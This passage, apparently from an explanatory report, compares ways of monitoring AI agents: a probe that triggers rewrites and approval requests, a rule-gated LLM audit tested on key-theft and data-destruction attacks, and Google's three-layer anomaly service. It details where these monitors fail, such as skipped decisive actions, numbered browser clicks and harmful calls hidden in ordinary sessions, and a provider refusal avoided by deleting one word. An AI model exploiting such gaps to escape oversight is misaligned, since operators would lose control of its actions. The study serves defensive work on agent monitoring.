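The final version combined the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, which tended to make different mistakes and were more accurate together than either was alone. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) generalises the approach with a method that learns which classifier to consult next, given the answers so far. Across seven classification tasks, the method gave better accuracy for the money than sending each case to one chosen model or working through a fixed sequence of models.

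When the probe in Fayyazi and colleagues' system first flags an action, the system alters the model's internal activity and has the agent write that step again. If the probe flags a later action, the system requests approval before carrying it out. In tests with one model, Gemma 4, this reduced violations from 70% to 9% of the cases in which the agent had originally violated its authority or been about to. It didn't prevent authorised work. When another model acted as the approver and passed on only unclear cases, a person saw 25% of the requests.

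### A gated audit of agents' actions

Zhang and colleagues tested a design in which fixed rules select which actions a language model audits before the agent takes them. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others match sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the agent's recent history and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run.

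The researchers compared this gated audit with an audit of every action in two simulated multi-agent systems. In the first, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key. In the second, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. Each test had ten attacks and ten harmless runs:

| | Tokens per run, every action audited | Tokens per run, gated audit | Saving | Attacks caught by each method |
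|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret key** | 72,200 | 13,100 | 82% | 10 of 10 |
| **Data store** | 27,300 | 3,800 | 86% | 10 of 10 |

Neither method raised a false alarm. But each test included only ten attacks, so a method that detects just 74% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten. The harmless runs were also easy, with the rules selecting only one action in the first test and none in the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future tests include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations. If a fleet often performs such operations, the rules would select more actions and save less.

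A larger test on OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks, showed what the savings can cost. It had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones:

| | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every action audited** | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.2 | 47,800 |
| **Gated, original rules** | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 34,000 |
| **Gated, tuned rules** | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.3 | 14,600 |

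The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but it caught fewer unsafe runs. For the tuning, a language model rewrote the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved a score that rewarded detections and penalised false alarms and token use. The difference between the second and third rows shows how much the results depend on this tuning. On a separate validation set, tuning doubled the false-positive rate from 12% to 24%, so the reduction in false alarms may not carry over to other work.

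Ten of the unsafe runs were caught only by the full audit. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded by number, so no rule could tell what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules could therefore recover only about half of the runs the gate missed.

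Many of the detections were refusals by the auditor's provider to process a request because of harmful content in the log, rather than judgements by the auditor. Without refusals, the gated audit's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. In one case, the provider refused a request because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word. Counting refusals as alerts is a safe policy, but an operator whose agents do legitimate security work could get many false alarms from it.

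Even the lower false-positive rate of 5.9% applies to each run. If every agent in the invented fleet completed one run a day, the gated audit would falsely flag about 590 agents a day, more than profiling does at a limit of 3. Having people review them would cost almost $18,000, and a 69% saving on tokens would not reduce that cost.

### Google's three-layer service

Google sells a combined design as a service. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, statistical models and small machine-learning models flag outliers in the logs, which reduces the traffic that needs further attention. The second analyses the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. The third examines individual tool calls, along with their parameters and what happened earlier in the conversation.

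The order resembles profiling followed by per-output checking, and Google presents it as a way to balance coverage and cost. The later layers check only the sessions that the first layer passes on, so they may miss a single harmful call in a session that looks statistically ordinary.

The service analyses logs after the event, so it doesn't slow agents down, but it can't prevent an action. It requires the operator to record the text of prompts and responses, which adds to storage costs and may not be possible where the text belongs to customers. Access is by request, and the overview gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or price. An operator could estimate all three by running the service for a few weeks alongside a random sample of fully checked sessions, with some planted attacks among them.
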